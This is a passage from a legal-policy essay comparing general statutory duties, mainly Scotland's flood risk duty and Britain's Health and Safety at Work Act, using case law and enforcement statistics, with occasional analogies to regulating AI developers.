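Most of the Act consists of much more specific duties. SEPA had to assess flood risk across the country by 22 December 2011 and map it by 22 December 2013. It then had to submit flood risk management plans in time for ministers to approve them by 22 December 2015, and it must review all of these about every six years. For each local district, a lead council must publish a plan setting out the timetable for each current measure, who will carry it out and how they will pay for it. The council must report on progress two to three years later. At the end of the cycle it must publish a second report, including the reasons why any of those measures were not carried out.

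These duties also deal with disagreement better than the general cooperation clause does. If the bodies in a district cannot agree on the local plan by the deadline, ministers decide what goes in it. If a council thinks SEPA has asked it for an unreasonable amount of information, either side can refer the dispute to ministers, whose decision is final. Nothing comparable happens automatically when a body stops attending meetings. Ministers can give SEPA and the responsible authorities binding directions, but they are not required to.

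Councils have a duty to clear rivers and streams, but they decide which works it covers. They must assess watercourses from time to time and list any clearance and repair works that they consider would substantially reduce the risk of flooding. Section 59 then requires them to carry out the listed works, provided that they consider the works compatible with the local plan. Once a blocked channel is on the list, anyone can see whether the council has cleared it.

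Councils can choose whether to build flood defences. Section 56 allows a council to do anything it considers will help to carry out the local plan, avert an imminent and serious flood, or otherwise manage flood risk. The Scottish Government's guidance states that councils have no duty to use these powers. The general duty still applies to this choice, so a council should make it with a view to reducing flood risk, but it can decide not to build.

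Moray Council, for example, investigated a range of measures for Garmouth, a village near the mouth of the River Spey. It found that a flood protection scheme would cost too much for the small number of properties it would protect, and a council committee decided not to pursue the options further. The minister responsible for flooding described the decision in a letter published in the Scottish Parliament's *PE2118* (2026), a set of papers on a local group's petition for a review of the 2009 Act. A decision like this is bad for Garmouth but consistent with section 1, since the same money might reduce risk more elsewhere.

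### The English version

The *Flood and Water Management Act 2010*, which covers England and Wales, is more explicit than the Scottish Act about moving risk from one place to another. Its definition of risk management includes actions that make a flood more likely in one place but less likely in another. It also relies on strategies, whereas the Scottish Act imposes a general duty to aim at lower risk.

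| | Scotland, 2009 Act | England, 2010 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Exercise flood functions "with a view to reducing overall flood risk" | Act consistently with the national strategy and, except for water companies, local ones |
| Cooperation | Required "so far as practicable" | Required, with no qualifier |
| Information | Public bodies must supply what SEPA or a lead council reasonably seeks | Bodies may share information in order to cooperate, and must answer requests from the Environment Agency or a lead council |
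| Penalty for withholding information | A fine on conviction, but only for people and firms outside the main public bodies | A civil penalty of up to £1,000 |
| If a body fails to act | Ministers can direct it | A minister can direct another body to do the work, and can make the first one pay |

The English cooperation duty looks stricter because it lacks the words "so far as practicable". The difference may be small, because the Act doesn't define cooperation. Two authorities could meet every month without agreeing on anything, and both could claim to have complied. The duty to answer an information request is much easier to enforce, because the request specifies what the authority wants and by when, and the Act sets out a penalty procedure.

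The English Act also provides a useful way to find out who should have acted. When a lead council becomes aware of a flood, it must investigate which authorities had relevant functions and whether they have used them or propose to, and then publish the results. It only has to do this to the extent that it considers necessary or appropriate, but an investigation produces evidence of what each authority did, which a record of the damage alone would not provide.

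### Whether a court has found a breach

A limited search found no ruling that any body has breached the Scottish general duty, though it may have missed one. The duty's wording makes a breach hard to prove. A claimant would probably have to show that a body carried out a flood function without any thought of reducing risk, or in a way that no reasonable body could have thought would reduce it. Claimants could seldom show this against a council that had flood studies on file.

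A Welsh case from January 2026 suggests how a court might decide a challenge to a refusal to protect someone, although it concerned a different statute. Natural Resources Wales, which manages flood risk from the main rivers in Wales, had decided to stop maintaining an embankment beside farmland on the River Conwy. It thought the protection no longer justified the public money. Two farmers, one an owner and one a tenant, sought judicial review.

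Judge Keyser (2026), in *R (Williams and Owen) v Natural Resources Wales*, rejected the claimants' argument that the agency had ignored relevant matters. Under the statute, the agency "may" maintain flood defences if it considers the work desirable having regard to the Welsh national strategy, which gives priority to homes. The judge held that the agency was entitled to conclude that spending more on the embankment was not justified.

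The farmers also argued that the decision interfered with their human right to peaceful enjoyment of their property. The judge thought this was not arguable. He wrote that they had "no legal right to be protected from flooding" and were really asking the court to expand their property rights.

### Why flooded owners seldom win damages

The leading case on private claims is *Marcic v Thames Water* (2003). Peter Marcic's house in north-west London flooded repeatedly from 1992 because too many houses had been connected to sewers that were adequate when they were built. Thames Water, the private company that ran the sewers, used a points system to decide which flooded properties to help first, and under it Marcic had no prospect of work in the foreseeable future. He sued in nuisance, the tort of interfering with someone's use of their land, and under the Human Rights Act.

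The Court of Appeal found in Marcic's favour, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously reversed its decision. Thames Water had a general duty under the Water Industry Act 1991 to provide and improve sewers so that its area was "effectually drained". Parliament had left enforcement of this duty to the water regulator and the Secretary of State, who could order the company to act. A householder could sue for breach of the duty only if the company disobeyed such an order, and Marcic had never complained to the regulator.

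The law lords held that he could not use a nuisance claim to bypass this arrangement. Money spent on one customer's sewer comes from other customers or delays work on their sewers, and a judge who hears from only one householder is badly placed to decide who should wait. The human rights claim failed because the arrangement as a whole, which included judicial review of the regulator, struck a fair balance.

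*Marcic* is unusually relevant to AI because the general duty it involved fell on a private company and used the word "ensure". If a statute placed a similar duty on AI developers and allowed only a regulator to enforce it, injured people might be unable to sue over a failure to take precautions. They would then depend on the regulator's willingness to act.

In 2024 the Supreme Court limited the effect of *Marcic* by allowing the owner of the Manchester Ship Canal to sue a water company that discharged sewage into the canal. The court distinguished a company that pollutes someone's property from one that has merely failed to build enough sewers.

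The courts made a similar distinction long before *Marcic*. In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1940), a drainage board used its power to repair a sea wall, but worked so incompetently that a farm stayed under water for months longer than necessary. The House of Lords held that the board did not have to pay damages, because it had no duty to repair the wall and had not made the flood worse. These are English cases, so they do not settle how a Scottish court would treat a claim based on section 1, but they suggest that such a claim would be unlikely to succeed.

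McFarlane explains that Scottish owners can claim compensation under section 82 of the 2009 Act when flood works themselves cause harm, but only in limited circumstances, including where a scheme lowers the value of their land. The farmhouse in the earlier example might therefore qualify, but a house that flooded because the council never built anything would not.

### The 2025 audit

Because there has been so little litigation, the best evidence on how the Scottish duty has worked comes from auditors. In August 2025, Audit Scotland published *Flooding in communities* for the Auditor General and the Accounts Commission, the watchdog for councils. The report examined how well public bodies were working with each other and with local people. The auditors reviewed documents, analysed data and interviewed officials from the government, SEPA, Scottish Water and other organisations. They used five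 council areas as case studies: Angus, Argyll and Bute, Dumfries and Galloway, Glasgow, and Moray. They did not assess individual flood schemes, the response to particular floods, or whether anyone had broken section 1.

Around 284,000 properties in Scotland are at risk of flooding, and the number may reach almost 400,000 by 2080. In 2015 the government expected the main programme for protecting them to cost about £350 million, for 40 major schemes that would protect around 15,500 properties. By 2025 the expected cost had risen to over £1 billion, for 32 schemes and around 14,000 properties. The expected cost per property had more than tripled, from about £22,600 to £74,600.

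These figures should be treated with caution, because the auditors had to estimate the number of properties for eight of the schemes, and much of the increase came from a single proposal at Grangemouth, which a separate taskforce has taken over. Cost per property also leaves out other benefits, such as protection for local businesses. The delays were real either way, since only 19 of the 40 schemes were complete by June 2025.

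When the money ran short, the government and COSLA, the body that represents Scottish councils, chose which schemes to continue by how far each had progressed, including whether there were binding contracts, rather than by need or expected impact. This is perhaps the closest thing in the audit to evidence of a breach, since a body that aims to reduce overall risk would normally ask which schemes reduce it most. The government could reply that finishing advanced schemes avoids wasting the money already committed to them and protects people sooner, and a court would probably accept that.

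#### Unclear roles

The auditors found that the Act does not clearly assign several jobs, including maintaining sustainable drainage systems, which hold back rainwater so that it can soak away, and dealing with flooding made worse by coastal erosion. Councils also interpret their duty to clear watercourses differently, so one may act where its neighbour would not. Residents sent from one organisation to another can get different answers and find no one willing to fix the problem.

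The cooperation clause has not prevented this. The auditors found good examples of joint work, but concluded that the basic conditions for it, such as clear roles and shared aims, mostly fell short of what was needed. Some councils were withdrawing from flood partnerships or had seen joint work decline as budgets tightened. The words "so far as practicable" make it hard to call that unlawful.

People who want more protection also have fewer options than people who want less. Residents can formally object to a proposed flood scheme, but there is no appeals process if a council fails to propose one.

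Glasgow Caledonian University's *Action urgently needed to tackle Scotland's flood risks, study warns* reports similar problems in two Scottish communities. Fiona Henderson and her colleagues found that unclear responsibilities let institutions avoid accountability and shift blame onto residents. Affluent and disadvantaged areas faced similar barriers. Two communities are too few to show how common this is across Scotland, but the findings are consistent with the national audit.

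#### Official responses

The auditors' recommendations included giving public bodies six months to agree which gaps in roles and data to tackle first, and 12 months to agree actions, timescales and responsibilities. In Audit Scotland's *Greater urgency needed to tackle flooding in Scotland's communities*, Stephen Boyle, the Auditor General, called on the government and other bodies to address the gaps urgently. Scottish Water told the Scottish Parliament's audit committee that it supported the recommendations. An auditor can publish recommendations and check on progress, but cannot order anyone to follow them.

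The government had already set up a group to oversee its new flood resilience strategy. It was also paying SEPA £600,000 to develop a database of more than 200 flood and coastal defences. Until then Scotland had no consistent national system for monitoring the condition of its defences, even though the Act had become law 16 years earlier.

The government's account of its own monitoring is in some tension with the audit. The auditors found no objectives, indicators or measures for tracking progress towards the Act's aims. Two months later the minister wrote, in a letter about the petition included in the Scottish Parliament's papers, that the government monitors the system through six-yearly plans, regular updates from councils and SEPA, published progress reports and audits. Both can be right, because ministers can learn from those reports whether a council has built the wall it promised,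 but not whether overall flood risk in Scotland has gone up or down.

### Attributing a change in risk

Even a good national measure of flood risk would not show whether anyone had complied with section 1. For example, in 2016 the council finished defences in Brechin, a town in Angus, that were meant to withstand a flood with a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year. In October 2023 Storm Babet overwhelmed them and damaged 138 homes on one street. The council has since reassessed the defences using newer climate projections, and now rates them as able to withstand a 1 in 50 flood.

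On those figures, the yearly chance of a flood that exceeds the defences has risen from 0.5% to 2%. This could happen without anyone neglecting the wall, since some of the increase may reflect a changing climate and some may correct an estimate that was too optimistic. The council spent the period building and finishing a flood defence, but an auditor who saw only that the risk had quadrupled might suspect a breach of duty.

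A council that postpones a scheme for lack of money might still have complied fully with section 1. In 2024/25, for example, the government and COSLA moved £26 million from flooding to a pay settlement for council staff, though the government says it restored the money the following year. Ministers have a weaker duty than councils, because the Act only requires them to have regard to the flood plans when they decide how much to give councils and SEPA for flood risk management. If a defence isn't built for lack of money, the council and ministers can blame each other.

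The fairest test would compare today's risk with what it would have been if the body had not acted, or had acted as well as it reasonably could. This comparison is sometimes possible for a single project. On the Eddleston Water, a river in the Scottish Borders, a partnership led by the Tweed Forum worked with more than 20 farmers to slow the flow of water through natural measures. The audit reports that these measures reduced peak flows by up to 30% and avoided flood damage worth an estimated £950,000. The figures come from the Tweed Forum, but they concern identifiable measures on one river.

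To do the same for section 1, someone would have to estimate how much flood risk Scotland would face if dozens of public bodies had made different decisions since 2009, and then work out each body's share of the difference. The Act does not require anyone to attempt this, and it would be hard even with decades of river records. The answer would still not establish a breach, because the duty is to aim to reduce risk, and a body can sincerely do that without succeeding.

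## Employers' general duty to keep people safe

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is the strongest evidence that courts and regulators can enforce a general duty to deal with risk. Its main duties are about as broad as the one in section 1 of the Scottish flood Act, but courts regularly convict companies of breaching them. One reason is that a court has to decide whether an employer exposed people to a risk and, if so, whether the employer could reasonably have done more about it. The court can do this without deciding whether the workplace is safer than it was last year, or who deserves the credit.

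### The case against detailed rules

The Act grew out of the 1972 report of a committee chaired by Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who had run the nationalised coal industry. For more than a century, Parliament had mostly dealt with dangers at work one at a time. According to History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Reflections on Robens*, this approach had produced nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations, which the Robens report called "an haphazard mass of ill-assorted and intricate detail".

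Robens thought much of this detail was irrelevant to the real problems. It was also slow to become law. In the years before the report, a new regulation for factories, offices or shops took five years on average to get there from first draft, and one took 15. A speaker in a House of Lords debate on the report, recorded in Hansard's *Safety and health at work*, complained that hardly any layman could pretend to understand the system. That was a serious flaw if managers and workers were supposed to take an interest in it.

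The report argued that a safety system should be based on future possibilities as well as past experience. A general duty does this better than a list of known dangers, because an employer who buys a machine that no regulation mentions still has to make it safe. Ministers can still make detailed regulations under the Act, and the regulator can approve codes of practice, but the general duties apply whether or not a regulation covers the danger.

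### How the sections fit together

Section 2(1) requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. Section 3(1) imposes a duty with the same qualifier to protect everyone else the business may affect, such as contractors, customers and neighbours. Section 33 makes it a crime to breach either duty. Under section 37, a director can also be guilty if the company's offence involved the director's consent, connivance or neglect.

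In Reid's classification these look like endeavour duties, which normally require the accuser to identify a missing precaution. Section 40 reverses the burden of proof on this point: once the prosecution has proved the rest of its case, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A prosecutor can therefore treat section 2 or 3 almost as an outcome duty, and the employer can answer that it did everything reasonable. (The general duty clause in American workplace law leaves more for the regulator to prove.)

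The main argument for the reverse burden is that the employer knows which precautions it considered and what they would have cost, while a prosecutor might struggle to find out. In 1975 an MP asked the government to put the burden back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because, according to Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof*, defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable as part of their statutory duty. An employer who had never thought about precautions would have trouble with the defence, but the Act was meant to deter roughly that conduct.

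The drawback is that a jury may have to convict an employer even if it has a reasonable doubt about whether the employer could have done more. In a 2002 case about a reversing digger, the Court of Appeal accepted that section 40 makes "some inroad into the presumption of innocence", as quoted in a later judgment published by the National Archives, but it upheld the section. In a passage quoted in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, the court noted that the prosecution must first prove that the defendant owed the duty and breached the safety standard. That can be hard to prove, for instance when nobody knows what caused an accident.

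### *R v Chargot*

An accident of that kind led to the main ruling on what the prosecution has to prove. In January 2003 Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck when it overturned, threw him from his seat and buried him under its load. According to *Chargot Limited*, a note from the barristers' chambers 9 St John Street, the prosecution over his death charged his employer, Chargot Limited, under section 2; the principal contractor, Ruttle Contracting Limited, under section 3; and a director, George Henry Ruttle, under section 37. A jury at Preston Crown Court convicted all three.

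Nobody established exactly why the truck overturned, according to CaseMine's case summary, *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*. The defendants argued on appeal that the prosecution had to identify and prove the particular acts or omissions that breached the duty. If they had been right, it would have been very hard to prosecute anyone over an unexplained accident.

The House of Lords rejected the argument in December 2008. In the leading speech, which the Court of Appeal quotes at length in *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009), Lord Hope said that sections 2 and 3 prescribe a result, "not any particular means of achieving it". The prosecution only has to prove that the employer failed to achieve the result, which it can do by proving that the employer exposed people to a risk. The employer must then show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, but only has to show that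 this is more likely than not. He contrasted these duties with sections 4 to 6, which set out more particular measures. A prosecutor who relies on those sections has to identify what the defendant failed to do.

Defendants are still entitled to fair notice of the claim against them. LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), a note from an association of criminal solicitors, describes this as the overriding test. The House of Lords thought the charges in *Chargot* met it by mentioning risks from driving or using dumper trucks.

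The convictions also show that the Act handles shared responsibility better than the flood duty does. Chargot and Ruttle Contracting each owed Riley a separate duty, so neither could escape conviction by blaming the other.

#### Lord Hope's qualification

Lord Hope accepted that some cases would need more evidence than this one. He said that "the facts will speak for themselves" when an accident injures someone at work, but if nobody has been injured, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer breached its duty. Even after an injury, the prosecution may have to prove more than the injury itself, for example how the defendant's business was liable to affect the victim under section 3.

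The risk must also be "material", which rules out trivial or fanciful dangers. Lord Hope gave the example of a headmaster convicted after an unsupervised pupil lost his footing on a playground step, with tragic consequences. The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction because it found no evidence that the school had exposed the child to a real risk.

When there has been an injury, however, the prosecution doesn't have to prove much. In the 2009 case, a nine-year-old boy visiting his grandparents' block of flats leaned through a 160 mm gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button on the inner side of the pillar. The gate opened and crushed him. The trial judge stopped the main charge against the company that had installed the gate's electrical components, partly because he thought the risk was not foreseeable.

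The Court of Appeal let the case continue. It held that the prosecution did not have to prove that the risk was foreseeable or that the company had caused the death. The gap was wide enough for a child to reach the button, and that was sufficient evidence of a breach to give the company a case to answer. A witness had said that installers commonly put the button there, but the court saw no reason to think that they did so beside a gap of that size.

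An employer can still argue in its defence that an accident was unforeseeable. But in a later appeal, reported by Local Government Lawyer, Lord Justice Hughes said that the general duties are not limited to obvious risks, so employers have to think deliberately about less obvious ones. This reduces the temptation to stay ignorant that Reed and colleagues noticed in other areas of regulation, because an employer who has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more will seldom benefit from having failed to look for risks.

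### A conviction without an injury

The Court of Appeal's *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive* (2024) suggests how much more evidence the prosecution needs when nobody has been hurt. Exolum runs Britain's main network of fuel pipelines. In December 2016 it found that someone had drilled into a buried pipeline in North Lincolnshire to steal fuel, and it sealed the hole with a temporary clamp.

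In March 2018 signs of fuel appeared in the groundwater, and managers decided to dig down and inspect the clamp. The pipe was carrying petrol at a pressure high enough to force it through a hole at around 250 mph. Exolum's policy was to lower the pressure and switch to a less flammable fuel, such as diesel, whenever staff suspected a leak. The managers chose to do neither. On the morning of the dig, contractors found pure petrol in a vent pipe beside the clamp. Later the project manager on site stopped work and reported a strong smell of fuel, but his superiors told him to carry on. The clamp was dripping like a tap, but no one was hurt.

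A jury convicted Exolum under sections 2 and 3. The company argued on appeal that a slow drip could not have caused a fire or explosion, so there had been only "a risk of a risk". The Court of Appeal disagreed, because nobody knew the size of the leak when the digging started and it was "pure chance" that the leak was not larger. But the court reduced the fine from £2.3 million to £1.5 million because it thought the trial judge had added too much for the number of workers at risk and given too little credit to an otherwise responsible company with a good record.

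This case is good evidence that a court can punish a company for creating a risk that never led to harm. But the prosecution had several advantages. There was a real leak, and experts could explain how petrol behaves under pressure. All the experts, including the defence's, agreed that a prudent operator who suspected a leak would have lowered the pressure and changed the fuel. Exolum's own policy required the same precautions, and a contractor had identified the risk of an explosion in writing before the work began. The case would have been much harder to prove if experts had disagreed about whether there was a danger, or if nobody had known how to reduce it.

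### What "reasonably practicable" requires

The test for the employer's defence comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. HSE, the national regulator, quotes the judgment in its guidance to inspectors. Lord Justice Asquith said the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner has a defence only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. An employer therefore can't refuse a precaution just because the sacrifice slightly outweighs the risk.

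Suppose ten people work beside a machine, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by it in any year. A guard that lasts 20 years would cut that chance to 2 in 100,000. The yearly reduction for each worker is 8 in 100,000, so the expected number of deaths prevented is:

10 workers × 0.00008 × 20 years = 0.016

If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the guard's benefit is worth £32,000. If a cost is grossly disproportionate once it exceeds three times the benefit (a disproportion factor of 3), the limit on the guard's cost is £96,000.

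The regulator's current figure is slightly higher. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of this is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output.

| Value of preventing a death | Benefit of the guard | Limit with a factor of 3 | Limit with a factor of 10 |
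|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000,000 | £32,000 | £96,000 | £320,000 |
| £2,264,000 | £36,200 | £108,700 | £362,200 |

The choice of factor matters much more here than the update to the value of a life, and no formula determines it. HSE believes the factor should rise with the risk, but acknowledges that no authoritative case has settled the question.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, the benefit of eliminating the risk is about £9,300. HSE thinks a company is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times the benefit, so this one might have to spend up to about £93,000.

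That is a small sum for preventing a disaster, and it depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of an explosion. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the limit would be about £9.3 million. According to the HSE checklist, estimates of how often major accidents happen and how severe they are will be uncertain. An employer can't rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone to show that it has done enough, or use one to justify an intolerable risk.

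#### Counting the cost

Employers can count the cost of installing and maintaining a precaution and any lost production, but must subtract the savings it brings. If the guard in the example cost £110,000 and saved £20,000 in repairs, its net cost would be £90,000. That is below the £96,000 limit, so the employer would have to fit the guard.

When HSE judges whether a precaution is "reasonably practicable", it ignores whether the particular employer can afford it, because it wants to hold all firms to the same standard. Ministers could plead limited resources in the fuel poverty case, so the same phrase can require a lot from a company and rather little from a government.

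However, an old plant may lawfully remain more dangerous than a new one, because adding a safety feature later often costs more than including it in the original design.

#### Good practice

Inspectors don't usually need any of this arithmetic. HSE thinks most of its judgements probably involve comparing what an employer does with relevant good practice, such as the regulator's published guidance. An employer who wants to depart from good practice on grounds of cost must show unequivocally that the alternative is at least as effective. A practice common across an industry is not automatically good practice, because the whole industry may be too lax.

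HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable") explains that good practice comes from discussions that lead to a consensus. For high hazards and for complex or novel situations, HSE builds on good practice with more formal methods, including cost-benefit analysis. The test is therefore harder to apply to a new technology than to familiar dangers, because there may be little good practice to compare an employer with and no accident record from which to estimate the risk.

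Even in ordinary workplaces, people disagree about what the phrase requires. The UK government's review *Reclaiming health*, by the risk researcher Ragnar Löfstedt, found that respondents overwhelmingly supported the phrase because it allows them to manage risks proportionately. The review also found general confusion about what the phrase means in practice, and many small businesses struggled to interpret it.

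### Improvement and prohibition notices

Inspectors can resolve some of that confusion by telling an employer what to do. Under section 21 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an inspector who believes an employer is breaking safety law, or has broken it and is likely to do so again, can serve an improvement notice. The notice identifies the provision, gives the inspector's reasons and sets a deadline for fixing the problem.

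Section 22 allows an inspector to serve a prohibition notice if an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury, or would do so if it went ahead. The inspector doesn't have to find a breach of the law, and the notice can stop the activity immediately. Inspectors can serve either kind of notice without waiting for an accident.

An employer's appeal to a tribunal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal orders otherwise. Keeping the prohibition in force puts safety first during the appeal, but it may halt an activity that later proves to have been safe.

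Disobeying a notice is a separate offence under section 33. In Reid's terms, the inspector can turn an endeavour duty into an operational one by giving a specific instruction and a deadline. The court can then focus on whether the employer followed the instruction.

Some employers ignore notices. HSE had served nine on Nofax Enterprises by the time of its sentencing hearing, where the judge said the firm had made no appropriate changes despite repeated visits. The notices did not make the firm safe, but they left a clear record of what its managers knew. After the hearing, the inspector said that HSE "will not wait until workers are seriously injured" before it acts.

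An inspector also has to find a danger before acting on it. HSE (2026) reports 14,927 proactive inspections in 2025/26, in addition to a separate programme for major hazards such as chemical works. Britain has millions of businesses, so most can expect to go many years without a visit.

### How often HSE enforces the law

The 2024/25 figures come from HSE's summary of its own performance. The 2025/26 figures come from *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), an account of HSE's annual meeting by the law firm Gordons. That account does not include the number of notices.

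| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions | 246 | 250 |
| Conviction rate | 96% | 88% |
| Total fines | Over £33 million | £34.5 million |
| Improvement notices | About 3,200 | Not given |
| Prohibition notices | About 1,200 | Not given |

These figures cover breaches of detailed regulations as well as the general duties, so they overstate how much enforcement depends on sections 2 and 3. They also leave out cases brought by local councils, which enforce the Act in some workplaces. One council prosecuted Gatwick Airport, for example, after a fire door badly injured a passenger's finger. In *Smith v Gatwick Airport Ltd* (2003), the High Court held that the magistrates' court should have inferred a risk from the circumstances, even though nobody knew why the door had started to close.

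The high conviction rates do not show that every breach is easy to prove. HSE chooses which cases to bring and will tend to avoid those it expects to lose, and some defendants plead guilty.

#### Prosecution after an injury

Most prosecutions probably follow an injury, although HSE's headline figures don't show how many do. *Chargot* gives prosecutors a reason to prefer injury cases, because the accident supplies much of the evidence.

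HSE's *News updates* from early 2026 include cases with and without injuries. A packaging company had to pay £433,000 after a worker suffered life-changing head injuries, and a council had to pay £80,000 after a lamppost collapsed onto a pedestrian. An engineering firm was fined £27,200 after an inspection found that its poor control of metalworking fluids was putting workers at risk of ill health. Fines depend partly on the size of the organisation, so the smaller fine doesn't prove that courts treat risks without injuries lightly.

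If the criminal courts mainly deal with past accidents, the number of convictions is weak evidence that a general duty can prevent harm. Notices are better evidence because an inspector can serve one as soon as they identify a danger, although some notices also follow accidents. HSE served about 18 notices for every prosecution it completed in 2024/25.

#### Fewer prosecutions

HSE prosecutes far fewer employers than it did a decade ago. The British Safety Council's *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern* reports that convictions fell from 672 in 2015/16 to 361 in 2018/19. Its later article, *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*, reports that prosecutions fell from 290 in 2021/22 to 216 in 2022/23. Prosecutions had recovered slightly to 250 by 2025/26, but these would have produced about 220 convictions, a third of the number in 2015/16.

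Employers' duties under sections 2(1) and 3(1) didn't change over that period, so the wording of the law can't explain the fall. HSE suggested in 2019 that solicitors were querying more cases in court and that some of its inspectors were new to the job. A well-drafted general duty still depends on a regulator with enough experienced staff to enforce it.

#### Fewer deaths

Supporters of the Act often point to the fall in deaths at work. Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, call the Act's impact "startling". They report more than 650 deaths a year when it became law and fewer than 200 when they were writing. Deaths have continued to fall since then. British Safety Council's *Britain records lowest ever annual worker fatalities, HSE statistics show* gives 495 deaths in 1981, 217 in 2005/06 and a provisional 126 in 2025/26. The latest figure is close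 to the 124 that HSE (2025) first published for the previous year.

The Act probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. Elliott and Appleby accept that other social and economic trends may have contributed. Britain closed its deep coal mines and lost much of its heavy industry over the same period, and the shift to office work would have reduced fatal accidents under almost any law. Machinery and medical care also improved. HSE's *Latest annual work-related fatalities published* describes a new international comparison that supports Britain's position as one of the safest places in the world to work, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the general duties from the effects of detailed regulations, the mix of industries and other differences between countries.

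Accident figures also leave out deaths from diseases caused by work. The same HSE release reports 2,146 deaths in 2024 from mesothelioma, a cancer, caused by past asbestos exposure. That is about 17 times the number of workers killed in accidents in 2025/26. Many of those exposures happened decades ago, and some of the employers no longer exist. *Chargot* made it easier to prosecute after a sudden accident, but it helps much less when the harm takes 30 years to appear.

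## How precise a duty must be before breach can be punished

Organisations accused of breaching a general duty often complain that the law never told them what to do. The complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. It is unfair to punish people under a rule whose demands they could not have known beforehand. Lawyers call this the principle of fair notice.
2. A general duty does not tell people what to do.
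3. Therefore, it is unfair to punish people for breaching a general duty.

This argument concerns what an employer could have known before the accident, whereas *Chargot* dealt with the narrower question of how much a prosecutor must tell the accused once a case has begun.

The first premise is hard to reject, but the amount of notice people deserve depends on who they are and what penalty they face. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products reserved for pharmacists argued that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his argument and held that a law can be clear enough even if people need legal advice to understand it, especially if they are professionals used to being careful. The US Supreme Court said in 1982 that it tolerates more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can be expected to look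 up the law, and in rules with civil rather than criminal penalties. A frontier developer can afford lawyers, but their advice won't help much if they can't predict what a court would decide.

Some forms of enforcement also provide notice themselves. An employer prosecuted for disobeying an improvement notice, for example, can hardly claim ignorance.

The second premise is true of a general duty's wording, but employers also know about past accidents, their own safety rules and what their competitors do. American courts have spent more than 50 years working out when that knowledge is enough to punish a breach.

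### What the American government must prove

The general duty clause, Section 5(a)(1) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, requires employers to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), uses the clause when no specific standard covers a hazard.

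In *National Realty* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an employer's duty covered only preventable hazards, because Congress meant the duty to be achievable. The court rejected a literal reading of "free from", which would make an employer liable for every recognised hazard, including those it could not prevent. According to Quimbee's *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, a foreman was riding on the running board of a front-end loader when its engine stalled on a ramp. He jumped off, and the loader toppled onto him and killed him. The company had a policy against such rides, and the government lost because it had not shown what else the company should have done to enforce it.

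Later courts developed this into a test with four elements, which the D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014) sets out. The government must prove that:

- an activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee;
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
- the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or did cause it; and
- there was a feasible way to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

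The government must also show that a reasonably prudent employer who knew the industry would have taken the precaution named in the citation, the document that accuses the employer of a breach. This largely answers the fair notice objection, because an employer is liable only if it could have worked out what to do. It also makes the American clause harder to enforce than the British duties, under which the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

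The clause does not cover a deadly hazard that neither the employer nor its industry has recognised. That is a serious gap for regulating a new technology, because some of its worst dangers may still be unknown.

### *SeaWorld v. Perez*

In February 2010 a killer whale called Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into a pool during a show at SeaWorld's park in Orlando, and she drowned. OSHA had no standard on working with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause for letting trainers perform close to the whales without adequate protection. It proposed a $70,000 penalty for a wilful breach. The administrative judge who first heard the case found the breach serious but not wilful, and reduced the penalty to $7,000. SeaWorld also had to keep trainers behind barriers or at a distance from the whales during shows, which probably mattered more to it than the fine.

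SeaWorld argued that its training programme already controlled the danger. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument two to one, largely because of SeaWorld's own records and precautions. Tilikum had killed a trainer at another park in 1991, and SeaWorld didn't let its trainers swim with him. Its incident reports described other whales biting trainers, and in 2006 one had repeatedly dragged a trainer underwater for about ten minutes. After Brancheau's death, SeaWorld stopped all its trainers from performing in deep water with whales and kept them further from Tilikum, which made it hard to argue that such precautions were infeasible.

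The majority rejected SeaWorld's argument that it had lacked fair notice on the same evidence. It thought SeaWorld could have anticipated that OSHA would require measures the company had already used after earlier incidents. SeaWorld also pointed out that California's regulator issued no citation after a whale attacked a trainer at its San Diego park. The court replied that this was a different regulator, which had warned in its report that trainers' safety in the water with the whale could not be guaranteed.

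The ruling seems fair to SeaWorld, but it could discourage other companies from keeping good records or taking voluntary precautions, since SeaWorld's helped the government prove its case. The second element of the test limits this problem, because OSHA can rely on what the industry knew even if the employer kept no records.

#### The dissent

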